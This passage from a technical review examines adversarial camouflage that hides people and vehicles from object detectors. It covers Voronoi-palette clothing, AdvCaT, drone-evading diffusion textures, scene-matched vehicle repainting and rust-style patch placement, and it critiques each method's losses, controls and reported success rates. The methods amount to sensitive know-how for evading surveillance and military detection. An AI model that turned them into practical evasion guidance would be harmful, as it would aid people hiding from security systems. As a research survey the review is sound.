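|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.29 | 0.86 → 0.47 |
| Coastal | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.26 | 0.88 → 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.45 → 0.39 | 0.61 → 0.26 | 0.86 → 0.51 |
| Urban 1 | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.65 → 0.29 | 0.88 → 0.40 |
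| Night 1 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.70 → 0.26 | 0.89 → 0.38 |

The patterns barely worked as pasted patches, which the researchers had expected because an ordinary patch can use any colour in any pixel. The same kind of pattern reduced AP by more than half with every palette when used as clothing. On new backgrounds, the absolute drop was larger for all five palettes, but the relative drop was slightly smaller, between 41% and 57%. The starting AP was much higher there, probably because cutting out the figures left a strong edge around each one that made it easier to find.

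No palette was best throughout. Sahara, which has the least varied colours, gave the strongest pasted patch and the weakest clothing on new backgrounds.

### Why the starting values matter

The starting value in each pair comes from reference patterns. For every palette, the Fraunhofer researchers generated three random layouts with the same colours and number of cells, so the drop excludes any effect ordinary splinter camouflage has on the detector.

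An unoptimised pattern can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) describes a pattern resembling a QR code that hides people from detectors using heat cameras. In tests on image files, the optimised pattern lowered the average precision of the YOLOv3 detector by 87.7%, but a random pattern of the same kind lowered it by 57.9%, and a blank patch by 30.1%.

The Voronoi reference patterns also had some effect of their own. When they covered the clothing on the original backgrounds, AP ranged from 0.59 with Coastal to 0.70 with Night 1. The tables give no AP for the same figures in their original clothes, so they do not show how much an ordinary splinter uniform would help its wearer avoid detection.

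### Exchanging the patches

Clothing covers more of a person than a pasted square does, which could by itself explain the stronger result. To test this, the Fraunhofer researchers dressed the rendered figures in the patterns from the pasting experiment and put them on new backgrounds. AP fell only from 0.86–0.89 to 0.79–0.81. The patterns optimised as clothing had lowered it to 0.38–0.51 while covering the same area, so most of the effect came from how they were optimised.

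In the reverse test, the clothing patterns lowered AP from 0.45 to 0.38–0.41 when pasted onto people in COCO, about as little as the patterns made for pasting. The researchers suggest that InriaPerson has too few images to produce a strong pattern. That may explain why the pasting patterns were weak, but not why patterns from the larger set also failed as pasted squares.

Two explanations remain for the success on clothing. The patterns may need to fill a garment with its natural outline, or they may exploit something particular to the rendered figures. The tests used new backgrounds but took figures from the same set as the optimisation, so they do not distinguish between these explanations. A test with clothing masks on photographs of real people would distinguish them.

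All these tests used image files, and nobody printed the patterns. The stencil leaves the patterns flat, whereas a real shirt folds and stretches. Changing the palette after the optimisation also removed nearly all of the effect, which matters for printing. The patterns also lowered AP on other YOLO versions.

### Camouflage clothing fitted to a body

*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) had already used Voronoi cells in an adversarial clothing texture called AdvCaT, which some later papers call AdvCamou. The texture imitates digital camouflage, a style made of small rectangular pixels that cluster into larger patches.

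In AdvCaT, each colour $i$ of the palette has its own group of control points $b_{ij}$, which play the part of the seeds. For a pixel at position $x$, the method adds up the influence of all points of a colour and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$w_i(x) = \sum_{j} e^{-\lVert x - b_{ij} \rVert / \alpha}, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_{k} w_k(x)}$$

The smoothing radius $\alpha$ works like the temperature in the Fraunhofer formula. The Fraunhofer weights are shares in a mixture, but $p_i$ is the probability that the pixel gets colour $i$. The software averages these probabilities over neighbouring pixels and draws one colour for each pixel, so the final pattern contains only palette colours and has ragged edges.

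A random draw gives the optimiser no gradual change to follow either. Hu and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-softmax, a standard method that adds a random number $g_i$ to the logarithm of each probability and selects the colour with the highest sum. A soft version blends the colours slightly during optimisation, but each pixel gets a single colour for testing and printing.

The researchers then gave the optimiser partial control over the randomness. Each random number comes from a value $u_i$ between 0 and 1, part of which is fixed and part of which the optimiser can set:

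$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad u_i = (1-r)\,u_i^{\text{fixed}} + r\,u_i^{\text{trained}}$$

Hu and colleagues set the share $r$ to 0.7. If a pixel can be green or brown and both fixed values are 0.5, the optimiser can move each $u_i$ between 0.15 and 0.85, and therefore each $g_i$ between −0.64 and 1.82. That is enough to turn the pixel brown if its chance of being green is 90%, but not at 95%. The control points thus still determine the colour inside each patch, while the optimiser can choose the colours of individual pixels near the edges.

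With $r$ at 1, the optimiser could give almost any pixel any palette colour, so the camouflage structure would barely constrain it. In the experiments, raising $r$ made the attack stronger but the pattern less like camouflage, and at 1 the pattern looked strange. A fixed palette alone therefore does not make a texture look military. A further loss term pushes control points of the same colour apart, because crowded points produce patches that are too small.

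Most of the remaining work was fitting the texture to a body. Hu and colleagues laid it out on the flat pieces of fabric that a tailor sews into a T-shirt or trousers, so that they could print the pieces without distortion. Cloth shifts as the wearer moves, so the optimisation has to include such shifts. But points that meet at a seam can lie far apart on the flat pieces, so when the researchers sheared the flat layout slightly, orange from the back of the shirt appeared on the sleeves.

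They therefore computed a second layout by pulling the edges of each seam together until they met, so that points that are adjacent on the body are also adjacent on the layout. For each point of the rendered shirt, the software finds its place on the joined layout, applies a smooth random warp there, and looks up the colour at the matching place on the flat pieces. A separate warp bends the 3D body and clothes.

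### What the printed clothes achieved

In digital tests, AdvCaT hid the rendered person from Faster R-CNN in 99.36% of cases, compared with 0.85% for random camouflage. The rate stayed between 95.18% and 99.52% when the overlap required for a detection (the IoU threshold) ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, which means the detector usually had no confident box anywhere near the person. Patterns optimised separately against YOLOv3 and Deformable DETR, a detector with a different design, achieved rates of about 94.5% and 88.8%.

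Hu and colleagues also tried several colour combinations and computed a new layout for each. All of the resulting patterns hid the person from Faster R-CNN more than 97% of the time. An attacker can therefore choose colours to suit a uniform and still get a strong attack, provided they optimise the layout afterwards. The palette then stays fixed, unlike in Yan and colleagues' scene-matched textures.

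For the physical test, three actors wore printed T-shirts and trousers and turned slowly in a circle, three metres from a camera set 1.55 metres high. The researchers filmed each actor once indoors and once outdoors and took 32 frames from each video, giving 192 frames per outfit. Faster R-CNN missed the person in 85.94% of the frames with AdvCaT, 19.27% with a version optimised without the two warps, and none with random camouflage. Most of AdvCaT's success in the physical test therefore depended on simulating the movement of cloth.

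The rates were almost equal indoors (86.46%) and outdoors (85.42%). These are strong results with a proper control, but the 192 frames come from six short videos, so they are not independent. The actors were also similar, all 175 to 178 cm tall and 25 to 27 years old, and turning on the spot is an easy movement for the attack.

### Retests with other poses and cameras

AdvCaT did less well when other researchers tested it under harder conditions. In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) tested it on people in many different poses. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated people walking under raised cameras. Wang and colleagues included AdvCaT in the AdvTiles comparison.

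| Test of AdvCaT | Conditions | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | rendered figure, many angles | 99.36% |
| Hu and colleagues | printed, turning on the spot | 85.94% |
| Wang and colleagues | rendered figure, varied weather and light | 73.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | rendered walking videos, raised cameras | 40.8% |
| Li and colleagues | rendered figures, varied poses | 28.5% |
| Li and colleagues | printed, free movement | 25% |

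The rows differ in detector and confidence threshold, so the gaps between them do not isolate the effect of movement. Each retest also appeared in a paper proposing a stronger attack, and the researchers had little reason to tune AdvCaT for the new conditions. Even so, three separate groups found lower rates than the original. Li and colleagues blame the static body model, which does not include how poses distort clothes. Their own printed clothing achieved 85% with free movement, so the task was hard but possible.

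Camera height is another likely cause. Zhou and colleagues placed their simulated cameras at angles of 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal, well above the eye-level view in the original test. AdvCaT hid the person in 21.0% of frames at 40 degrees and in 58.2% at 70 degrees. The other three older attacks in the comparison also did better at the steepest angle, perhaps because YOLOv3 is worse at finding people from above whatever they wear. The comparison does not include a result for ordinary clothing, which would have shown whether this is the reason.

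Wang and colleagues also tested random camouflage, which reached well over half of AdvCaT's attack success rate at two viewing angles. When the camera saw the rendered figure from the side, AdvCaT had a success rate of 77.0% and random camouflage had 49.3%, so the optimisation added only about 28 percentage points. At 45 degrees from the front, AdvCaT had 19.6% and random camouflage 14.1%, a difference of less than six points.

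### Newer designs with a fixed palette

Zhou and colleagues kept the control points of AdvCaT but changed how the palette is chosen and what is optimised. They started from shop photographs of Southeast Asian-style clothes and reduced each garment to six colours. Software then replaced each colour with the nearest printable one. Each colour has up to 600 control points, which start where that colour appears in the original garment. The finished texture therefore resembles an existing product rather than a military pattern, but the principle is the same.

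The loss covers a whole walking sequence and gives more weight to the frames in which the detector's confidence is highest, so the optimiser works mainly on the frames where the attack is failing. In a two-frame sequence with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights would be 0.83 and 0.17. A cloth simulator generates the folds and swings of the fabric.

In simulated videos, this clothing hid the person from YOLOv3 in 94.7% of frames on average, and the printed version did so in 86.2%. The detector never found the person in 73.6% and 39.6% of videos, respectively. This second measure is often the relevant one for somebody walking past a camera, because a single detection can raise an alarm. When the researchers optimised frame by frame instead, the printed clothing hid the person in 71.3% of frames, but for the whole video in only 4.2% of cases.

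Wang and colleagues moved further from AdvCaT by dropping control points altogether. They argue that a limited set of points determines each region only indirectly, which makes it hard to refine the detail inside a region. This criticism fits the Voronoi formula, in which each cell has one flat colour and the optimiser can only move its borders.

AdvTiles instead builds the clothing from square tiles, each containing a small piece of camouflage in the palette colours. The optimiser can move and resize the coloured regions within a tile, make their outlines more or less wavy, and sharpen or soften their borders. At the same time, it selects a tile for each square of a grid, using the same Gumbel-softmax method as AdvCaT.

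Badly matched tiles would produce a visible grid, so three further loss terms control the layout. One rewards neighbouring tiles whose edges fit together, and another penalises jumps in colour across the joins. The third encourages variety, since a shirt covered with copies of one tile would look repetitive. These terms serve the same purpose as a naturalness loss, but they compare the texture with rules for a continuous pattern rather than with a picture of real camouflage.

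Against YOLOv5, AdvTiles had an ASR of 97.5% in image files, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT. Its ASR stayed above 95% from every horizontal angle, including those at which AdvCaT had hardly beaten the control. Wang and colleagues also had the clothing made, and report an ASR above 90% at most angles in front of a real camera, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

More tiles give the optimiser more freedom, but in the team's tests the attack was strongest with 76 tiles, and adding more only lengthened the computation.

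## Textures matched to the surrounding scene

A fixed palette makes clothing look military anywhere, but it cannot adapt to the wearer's surroundings. To hide the wearer from people as well as from a detector, the texture has to match the colours around it. Recent methods create the texture with a generative model, a network trained on many existing pictures to produce new ones, and use additional loss terms to make the texture resemble the surroundings.

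### Earlier attempts to fool people and detectors together

Researchers tried to match textures to scenes before they used diffusion models to do so. *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) describes a two-stage method for optimising the texture of a 3D object. The first stage compares the rendered object with several pictures of the scene and adjusts the whole texture until the two look alike. The second stage adds the adversarial loss, which can undo part of the match. An adaptive variant repeats the first stage for each scene picture, so the texture changes with the environment.

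Dual Attribute Adversarial Camouflage, a technique that Hübner and Schwegmann (2023) credit to a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, is meant to conceal an object from human observers and mislead a neural network with the same pattern. Their paper, *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage for counter-AI reconnaissance*, suggests two ways to confuse more than one network without weakening the camouflage against people, but the results come from first tests.

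*Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem in pictures taken from above and lists "visual harmony" among its keywords. The paper probably describes the StyleGAN3 method that the Fraunhofer researchers called the closest to their own Voronoi patterns. The attacker optimises only the random numbers that StyleGAN3 turns into a picture, so every candidate is a picture that the generator can produce.

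### How attackers steer a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, software takes a picture $z_0$, usually compressed into a smaller array of numbers, and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when the picture is almost clean and close to 0 when it is almost pure noise. The network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $z_t$. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, typically in a few dozen steps, while a text prompt guides the network towards a subject such as "grass". The pictures tend to look ordinary because the network has learned from ordinary pictures.

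An attacker can optimise the initial noise, the prompt or the network itself. In *Diff-NAT*, Yan, Zou and colleagues alternate between optimising the noise and the prompt. They start with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and let the optimiser change the numbers that represent the word "dog", so the picture can shift towards another kind of animal or object. The resulting patches resemble natural things but are unrelated to the scene.

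*Diff-NAT* argues that earlier attacks left the optimiser fewer pictures to search by fixing the style, the reference picture or the category in advance. With a free category, its patch lowered the average precision of YOLOv2 to 4.37%, compared with 9.70% for the best earlier method. Matching a texture to a scene restricts the search again, because the texture has to look like its surroundings.

### VFACamou's losses

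VFACamou, developed by a different group (Yan and colleagues), produces printed clothing meant to hide people from drones. A diffusion model generates a flat texture from a text prompt. One published example uses the prompt "trunk". The software wraps the texture around a 3D body in various poses, places the body in front of a background and runs the detector on the resulting image. Yan and colleagues say little about how the losses act on the diffusion model but describe the rest of the optimisation in detail.

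The adversarial loss depends on the worst remaining box. For each box $i$, write $\text{IoU}_i$ for its overlap with the person's true position and $c_i$ for its confidence, and let $\tau$ be the confidence threshold:

$$L_{adv} = \max_i \big[\, \text{IoU}_i \cdot \mathbb{1}(c_i > \tau) \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{class}_i = \text{person}) \,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector draws two person boxes, one with a confidence of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.7, the other with a confidence of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.2. The loss is 0.7. If the confidence of the first box falls to 0.4, that box no longer counts and the loss drops to 0.2.

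A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, however, would not change the loss. As published, the formula gives the optimiser gradual guidance only on where the boxes lie, so one would expect the optimiser to push boxes off the person. But the ASR on Faster R-CNN barely changed when the required overlap rose from 0.01 to 0.5, going from 93.10% to 93.18%. If the boxes had merely shifted or shrunk, it would have risen sharply, as it did for AdvTexture. The boxes must mostly have disappeared or changed class, perhaps because the researchers' code uses a smoother version of the formula.

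The naturalness loss has two parts, one for colour and one for contrast. The colour loss compares the texture with a set of military reference colours such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey:

$$L_{color} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \min \lVert C_{tex} - C_k \rVert_2^2$$

Here $C_{tex}$ is a colour in the texture, $C_k$ is a reference colour and $w_k$ is a weight that depends on where the wearer will be. For a forest, green would have a high weight and desert yellow a low one. Unlike the Voronoi patterns, the texture may contain colours other than the reference colours, but they raise the loss.

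Yan and colleagues explain that the minimum lets different regions of the texture take different colours. But because the sum runs over the reference colours, the formula can also be read as finding the closest match for each of them anywhere in the texture. On that reading, a bright pink shirt with one small spot of every reference colour would have a loss of zero. Comparing each region of the texture with its nearest reference colour would fit the explanation better and penalise the pink.

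The contrast loss keeps the pattern from becoming too flat or too harsh. It is the squared difference between the texture's variance within small windows and a target value, averaged over several image scales. In an invented example where black is 0, white is 1 and the target variance is 0.01, a window that is half 0.4 and half 0.6 has exactly the target variance, so its loss is zero. A flat window has a variance of 0 and a loss of 0.0001, while a window that is half black and half white has a variance of 0.25 and a loss of 0.0576, which is 576 times as large. The loss therefore mainly penalizes the garish, high-contrast textures that an unrestrained attack tends to produce.

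In these formulas, the place affects the colours only through the weights $w_k$. The optimiser pulls the texture towards whichever standard colours suit that kind of terrain, rather than the exact brown of the soil behind the wearer. The actual background affects the lighting. A separate network estimates the brightness, colour and main direction of the light in the background picture, and the software renders the body under the same light. This prevents the optimiser from relying on a brightly lit figure in a dark scene.

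### Viewpoint, scale and the 93% result

For each training picture, the software places the camera at a random position around the person, 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. These angles are low for a drone, because at a horizontal distance of 50 metres, 18 degrees puts it only about 16 metres above the person. Zhou and colleagues tested their clothing at 40 to 70 degrees. VFACamou's training does not cover such steep views, in which the head and shoulders hide much of the clothing.

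The software also shrinks the person to 30, 35, 40 or 45% of the original height. The largest figure is 1.5 times as tall as the smallest, like a person seen from 20 metres rather than 30. Varying the size during optimisation raised the share of cases in which the texture hid the person from Faster R-CNN from 58.96% to 93.02%, which cut detections to about a sixth.

These are white-box results on rendered people, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. When Yan and colleagues optimised the texture against YOLOv8, its ASR on that detector was 66.86%. The strongest earlier method in their comparison, UV-Attack, achieved 43.28% on Faster R-CNN and 58.36% on YOLOv8. The new texture's advantage is very large on the older Faster R-CNN but 8.5 percentage points on the newer YOLOv8. AdvCaT achieved 3.64% on Faster R-CNN in this comparison, lower than in any of the earlier retests.

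The comparison does not include an unoptimised texture from the same diffusion model as a control. Clothing with a tree-bark print could make people harder to detect without any attack, so the print alone may account for some of the 93%. Yan and colleagues also tested the attack without the naturalness loss, but only to see how well the colours matched, so how much the matching weakens the attack is still unknown.

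### One person filmed by drone

For the physical test, Yan and colleagues printed the texture optimised against Faster R-CNN on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers. One person wore them outdoors while a drone filmed from changing angles and distances. The researchers do not give the number of scenes. They ran Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, SSD, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the footage and plotted the share of frames in which each detector missed the person, at several confidence thresholds. They conclude that the texture remains effective in the real world.

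In such a chart, a curve can only rise or stay level as the threshold increases. A high ASR at a high threshold may only mean that the detector was unsure about a small figure seen from the air. ASR at low thresholds is more informative, because a person who goes undetected there received a very low confidence score or none at all.

The trial does not include a flight with the same person in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how often the detectors would have missed such a small figure anyway. Frames from the same video are also not independent, as in the AdvCaT test. The trial shows that the clothing can be printed and can work outdoors, but it is too small to give a success rate for other people or terrain.

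### Editing a vehicle to match its photograph

Fang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, use a diffusion model to repaint only the vehicle in a real photograph, without a 3D model. Their paper, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, argues that 3D methods need exact shapes, camera positions and lighting, which are usually available only in simulators with few vehicles and scenes. Photographs are plentiful, and each one contains the surroundings the vehicle should match.

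Two strategies determine what the vehicle should look like. The image-level strategy copies the style of a band of pixels immediately around the vehicle, but a moving vehicle would then need constant repainting. The scene-level strategy therefore imitates something common in that kind of scene, such as water for a boat on a lake or grass for a vehicle in the countryside.

Language models that can process images sort the photographs into scene types and list the objects in them. For each type, the researchers select one common concept, generate a picture that contains it and cut out the part showing it as the style reference. Some pairings are odd. In the aerial photographs, cars in car parks take on the style of trees, so their leafy green matches something in the scene but not the grey asphalt next to them.

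The repainting itself is done by Stable Diffusion together with ControlNet, an additional network that makes the output follow a given outline or shading. Training ControlNet takes place in two stages. In the first, it learns to repaint vehicles without any detector involved, using the loss

$$L_1 = L_{struct} + \alpha L_s + \beta L_b$$

The structure loss $L_{struct}$ compares the lightness of the old and the new vehicle pixel by pixel, which keeps windows, wheels and edges in place. The style loss $L_s$ compares the vehicle with the reference area, and the background loss $L_b$ rewards an accurate copy of the surroundings. The image-level strategy gives each vehicle its own reference area, so it needs $L_b$. Reproducing the background helps the network pick up the right colours and light. The scene-level strategy sets $\beta$ to zero.

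Like AdvCam, the method measures style with neural-network features, but it compares only their averages, not how they occur together. In the earlier example, the rust and the smooth brown paint contained equal amounts of brown and of roughness. Their averages would be identical, so a loss computed from that layer alone could not distinguish them. The averages in other layers may still differ.

Structure and style also conflict. Matching a black car with a lightness of 0.2 perfectly to pale gravel with a lightness of 0.8 adds $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the structure loss. The car is therefore likely to take on the gravel's hue but remain too dark. Fang and colleagues similarly observed that their vehicles matched the reference areas well in hue, but sometimes not in shading and strength of colour.

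### Adding the detector in the second stage

The second stage continues the training with two more terms:

$$L_2 = L_1 + \lambda L_{adv} + \gamma L_c$$

The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ falls as the detector becomes more confident that the vehicle is background. To compute it, the software pastes the repainted vehicle back into the original photograph, so that changes elsewhere in the picture cannot help the attack.

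The researchers noticed that the network could fool the detector by slightly shifting the vehicle's colour, which hardly changed the style loss. They therefore added the colour loss $L_c$, which penalises any difference in colour between the new vehicle and the one produced by a frozen copy of the network from the first stage.

The detector needs a finished picture, but a full run of the diffusion model takes 30 steps, which would be slow to repeat throughout training. Rearranging the noise formula gives an estimate of the final picture in a single step, where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the noise that the network predicts:

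$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The estimate is good when there is little noise but becomes poor as the noise increases. An error of 0.1 in the predicted noise changes the estimate by 0.075 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64 and by 0.49 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.04.

Training is split into two stages because the network's early estimates are poor. At first, it often draws something arbitrary where the vehicle should be. The detector finds no vehicle there, so the adversarial loss is low even though the attack has achieved nothing. When the researchers combined everything in one stage, this misleadingly low loss disrupted training, and the vehicles matched their surroundings less well.

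Once trained, the method needs no optimisation for each new photograph. It repaints a picture in 7 to 8 seconds, compared with about 22 seconds for AdvCam.

### Results on street-level and aerial photographs

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 400 photographs from COCO and 728 aerial photographs from LINZ, a New Zealand collection with a resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel. They attacked Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, a detector built on a vision transformer. The table gives AP50, the average precision at a required overlap of 0.5, in percent. In cells with two values, the first is for the image-level strategy and the second is for the scene-level strategy.

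| Test | Clean | Style only, no attack | AdvCam | Diff-PGD | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 67.2 / 65.1 | 64.7 / 66.4 | 61.1 / 64.6 | 15.0 / 16.6 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 73.6 / 72.1 | 70.5 / 68.3 | 68.5 / 68.5 | 19.2 / 12.5 |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 92.4 / 77.2 | 90.5 / 88.6 | 73.2 / 66.4 | 18.3 / 27.5 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8 | 85.2 / 52.9 | 84.1 / 80.8 | 62.3 / 59.6 | 13.7 / 11.1 |

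The "style only" column is the most useful control, because it shows what ordinary matching achieves without an adversarial loss. The effect varies widely. Making aerial cars resemble a typical part of the scene lowered ViTDet's score from 97.8 to 52.9, just over half of the full drop, while matching with the image-level strategy lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only 5.9 points out of 80. The adversarial loss therefore adds a great deal in every test, but a scene-matched vehicle can be hard to detect even without it.

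The gap to AdvCam and Diff-PGD, a later method that adds a diffusion model to the same idea, is probably larger than the actual progress. Both were designed to fool classifiers, and Fang and colleagues had to give them a new adversarial loss for this test. In several cases they did no better than restyling without an attack, which suggests they were poorly suited to the task. AP50 never fell below 72.5 under four other attacks, which used noise or patches, but a patch changes only part of the vehicle.

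The attack does not depend on one particular set of concepts. With a second set, in which, for example, clouds replaced the sky and beaches replaced water, AP50 was between 14.5 and 24.8. The attack also worked with a newer version of Stable Diffusion, but it was noticeably weaker on COCO, where scene-level AP50 rose from 16.6 to 27.9 with Faster R-CNN and from 12.5 to 29.7 with ViTDet. The researchers nevertheless call the newer version's performance comparable.

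### Camouflage from a projector

Fang and colleagues used 3D-printed models 18 cm long instead of painting real vehicles, and projected the pictures onto them in a nearly dark room. They first projected the original photograph and took a picture of the model with a smartphone. The detector was almost as confident as before. They then computed the camouflage from this picture, projected it onto the model and photographed the model again.

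The detector missed the vehicle in all 15 test images, nine based on LINZ and six on COCO. With so few images, this result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 18%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. It also depends on unusually high confidence thresholds of 0.948 for LINZ and 0.806 for COCO, which the researchers chose from the detector's accuracy on other images. Some COCO vehicles scored up to about 0.7 and could have counted as detections at the 0.5 threshold that Yan and colleagues used.

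The set-up also avoids most of the difficulties of camouflaging a real vehicle. The phone was next to the projector, so it photographed the camouflage only from the direction for which the software had computed it. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model 3D shape, material or changes of viewpoint. It produces an altered photograph, so photographs of the same lorry from different sides could lead to designs that do not fit together at the edges.

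The lightness used in the structure loss causes a related problem, because it mixes the paint with shadows and reflections. A dark area in the edited picture may be dark paint or the shaded side of the vehicle, and a painter would need to know which. A 3D method can separate the paint from the lighting. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combines a diffusion model with a 3D renderer, and the journal version describes randomly changing the light, material and viewpoint during the optimisation.

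### The cost of fitting one place

A texture that matches one place may stand out in another. The problem is worst for the image-level strategy, which matches a vehicle's texture to one parking space. It is smaller for VFACamou, whose reference colours suit a type of terrain, but those colours cannot be changed once the cloth is printed.

A compromise colour between two places reduces the worst mismatch but matches neither place exactly. Suppose the colours of a forest and a desert are a squared distance $D$ apart. A texture in the forest colour has a mismatch of 0 in the forest and $D$ in the desert, while a colour halfway between them has a mismatch of $D/4$ in both. A pattern with patches of both colours would satisfy VFACamou's colour loss if the weights were equal, but half of its area would contrast with the ground in either place.

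Fang and colleagues tested part of this problem by pasting two vehicles with scene-level camouflage from each of their five scene types into five new backgrounds of the same type, some with different weather or seasons. Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 99.5 with the clean vehicles and 38.2 with the camouflaged ones. The camouflage therefore still reduced detection in new backgrounds, though probably by less than in the original scenes, where AP50 was 16.6 on a larger set of images.

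All of these moves were between similar places, such as from one lake to another. A water-coloured boat on a trailer in a city street would be a harder test of both the attack and the disguise. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues asked people to find a matched object in a different kind of scene, so their studies don't show how different the scene must be before the matched texture makes the object easier to spot.

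## Where the texture is placed and how much it must cover

A texture meant to blend into its surroundings has to cover most of the object, because any bare part would stand out. A rust stain can be much smaller, and has to be if the object is to look worn but still in use. The attacker must then choose where to put the stain, because in a bad position it changes pixels that hardly affect the detector.

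### From an attention map to a mask

An attention map shows how strongly each part of an image influences a model's output. The best-known technique, Grad-CAM, comes from work on classifiers. *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (2021) adapts it to detectors by taking the box with the highest class score and tracing that score, $y$, back to a convolutional layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the output of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions, the weight of the channel and the value of the map are

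$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The weight measures how much the score would rise if the channel's outputs rose. Suppose one channel responds to the lettering on a stop sign and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to plain red and has a weight of 0.1. On the letters, the channels' outputs are 2 and 1, so the map's value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. On the bare red surface, the outputs are 0 and 3, so the value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

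The software enlarges the map to the size of the image and applies a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the mask includes the letters but not the bare red surface. The texture then fills the mask, which is irregular and has a coarse outline. If each value in the layer's grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, the map cannot single out a bolt or a narrow seam.

Deng and colleagues used an attention technique and a preset size limit to choose the area for their *Rust-Style Patch*. But an attack does not always do the most damage in the parts a detector relies on. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) therefore combines two maps to place several small patches on aircraft seen from above. The first is an ordinary attention map. To make the second, the researchers add a faint perturbation to the whole image in ten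 steps and measure where further changes would affect the detector most. They weight the maps 0.6 and 0.4, and place the patches at the centres of the strongest clusters.

In the test, the patches covered 9% of the target's box. Random placement gave an attack success rate of 67.6%, the ordinary attention map 86.1%, the second map 79.3% and the combination 88.2%. Most of the benefit came from the ordinary map, and adding the second raised the success rate by only about two percentage points.

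No such map is sure to show the best position, as Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) showed for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. They moved ready-made patches across photographs in steps of two pixels and recorded the classifier's output at each position. One patch covering 5% of the image could change the label of 84% of the photographs when placed in the best position for each. It succeeded on 46% when placed where a separate network detected the most of an object, and on 39% when placed at random.

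The 84% is a generous upper limit, because it counts a photograph if even one of thousands of positions worked, and a plain grey square might also have changed some of the labels. A comparable map for detectors would be more useful here. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that the early detector attack DPatch was somewhat insensitive to location, but that the DPatch experiments did not search positions densely.

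### How large the rust patch had to be

Deng and colleagues also varied the size of the rust patch in image files. The table shows the share of the target that the patch covered, the ASR, and the structural similarity to the clean image, which equals 1 for identical images.

| Coverage | ASR | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 7.7% | 0.985 |
| 10.2% | 61.5% | 0.917 |
| 13.5% | 95.7% | 0.913 |
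| 20.4% | 96.2% | 0.897 |
| 33.6% | 96.6% | 0.854 |
| 40.0% | 97.1% | 0.812 |

Between 6.0% and 13.5% coverage of the target, each additional percentage point of area raised the attack success rate by almost 12 points. Tripling the area from 13.5% added only 1.4 points, while similarity to the clean image fell from 0.913 to 0.812. This made 13.5% the clear choice, and Deng and colleagues also used it for their printed tests.

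The attention map explains part of the flattening. Lowering its threshold adds the most influential pixels to the mask first, so later additions matter less. The steep rise may have a simpler cause, since ASR depends only on whether confidence has fallen below the confidence threshold. If ten signs start with confidences between 0.85 and 0.95, and each loses 0.05 for every percentage point covered, all ten fall below a threshold of 0.4 between 9% and 11% coverage, even though their confidences fall steadily.

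The curve comes from YOLOv3 and one kind of target, so another detector could need more or less coverage. It is also of little help in choosing the best size for a printed patch. The 13.5% patch almost always worked in image files but failed about a third of the time in print. A larger stain might have failed less often, but Deng and colleagues did not publish a test of printed patches in other sizes.

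Duan and colleagues found a similar dependence on size with AdvCam. They attacked classifiers on 2,000 photographs from 50 categories, and enlarging the altered region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels raised the success rate by up to 40%. They chose the location and style at random, so part of the gain may have come from larger regions being more likely to cover something important.

In a separate test of shape and location, AdvCam succeeded with regions both at and away from the object's centre. But Duan and colleagues increased the weight on the adversarial loss until each attack worked. The test therefore shows that many regions can work, but not how much more conspicuous the texture has to become in a poor region.

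### On the object, beside it or in several pieces

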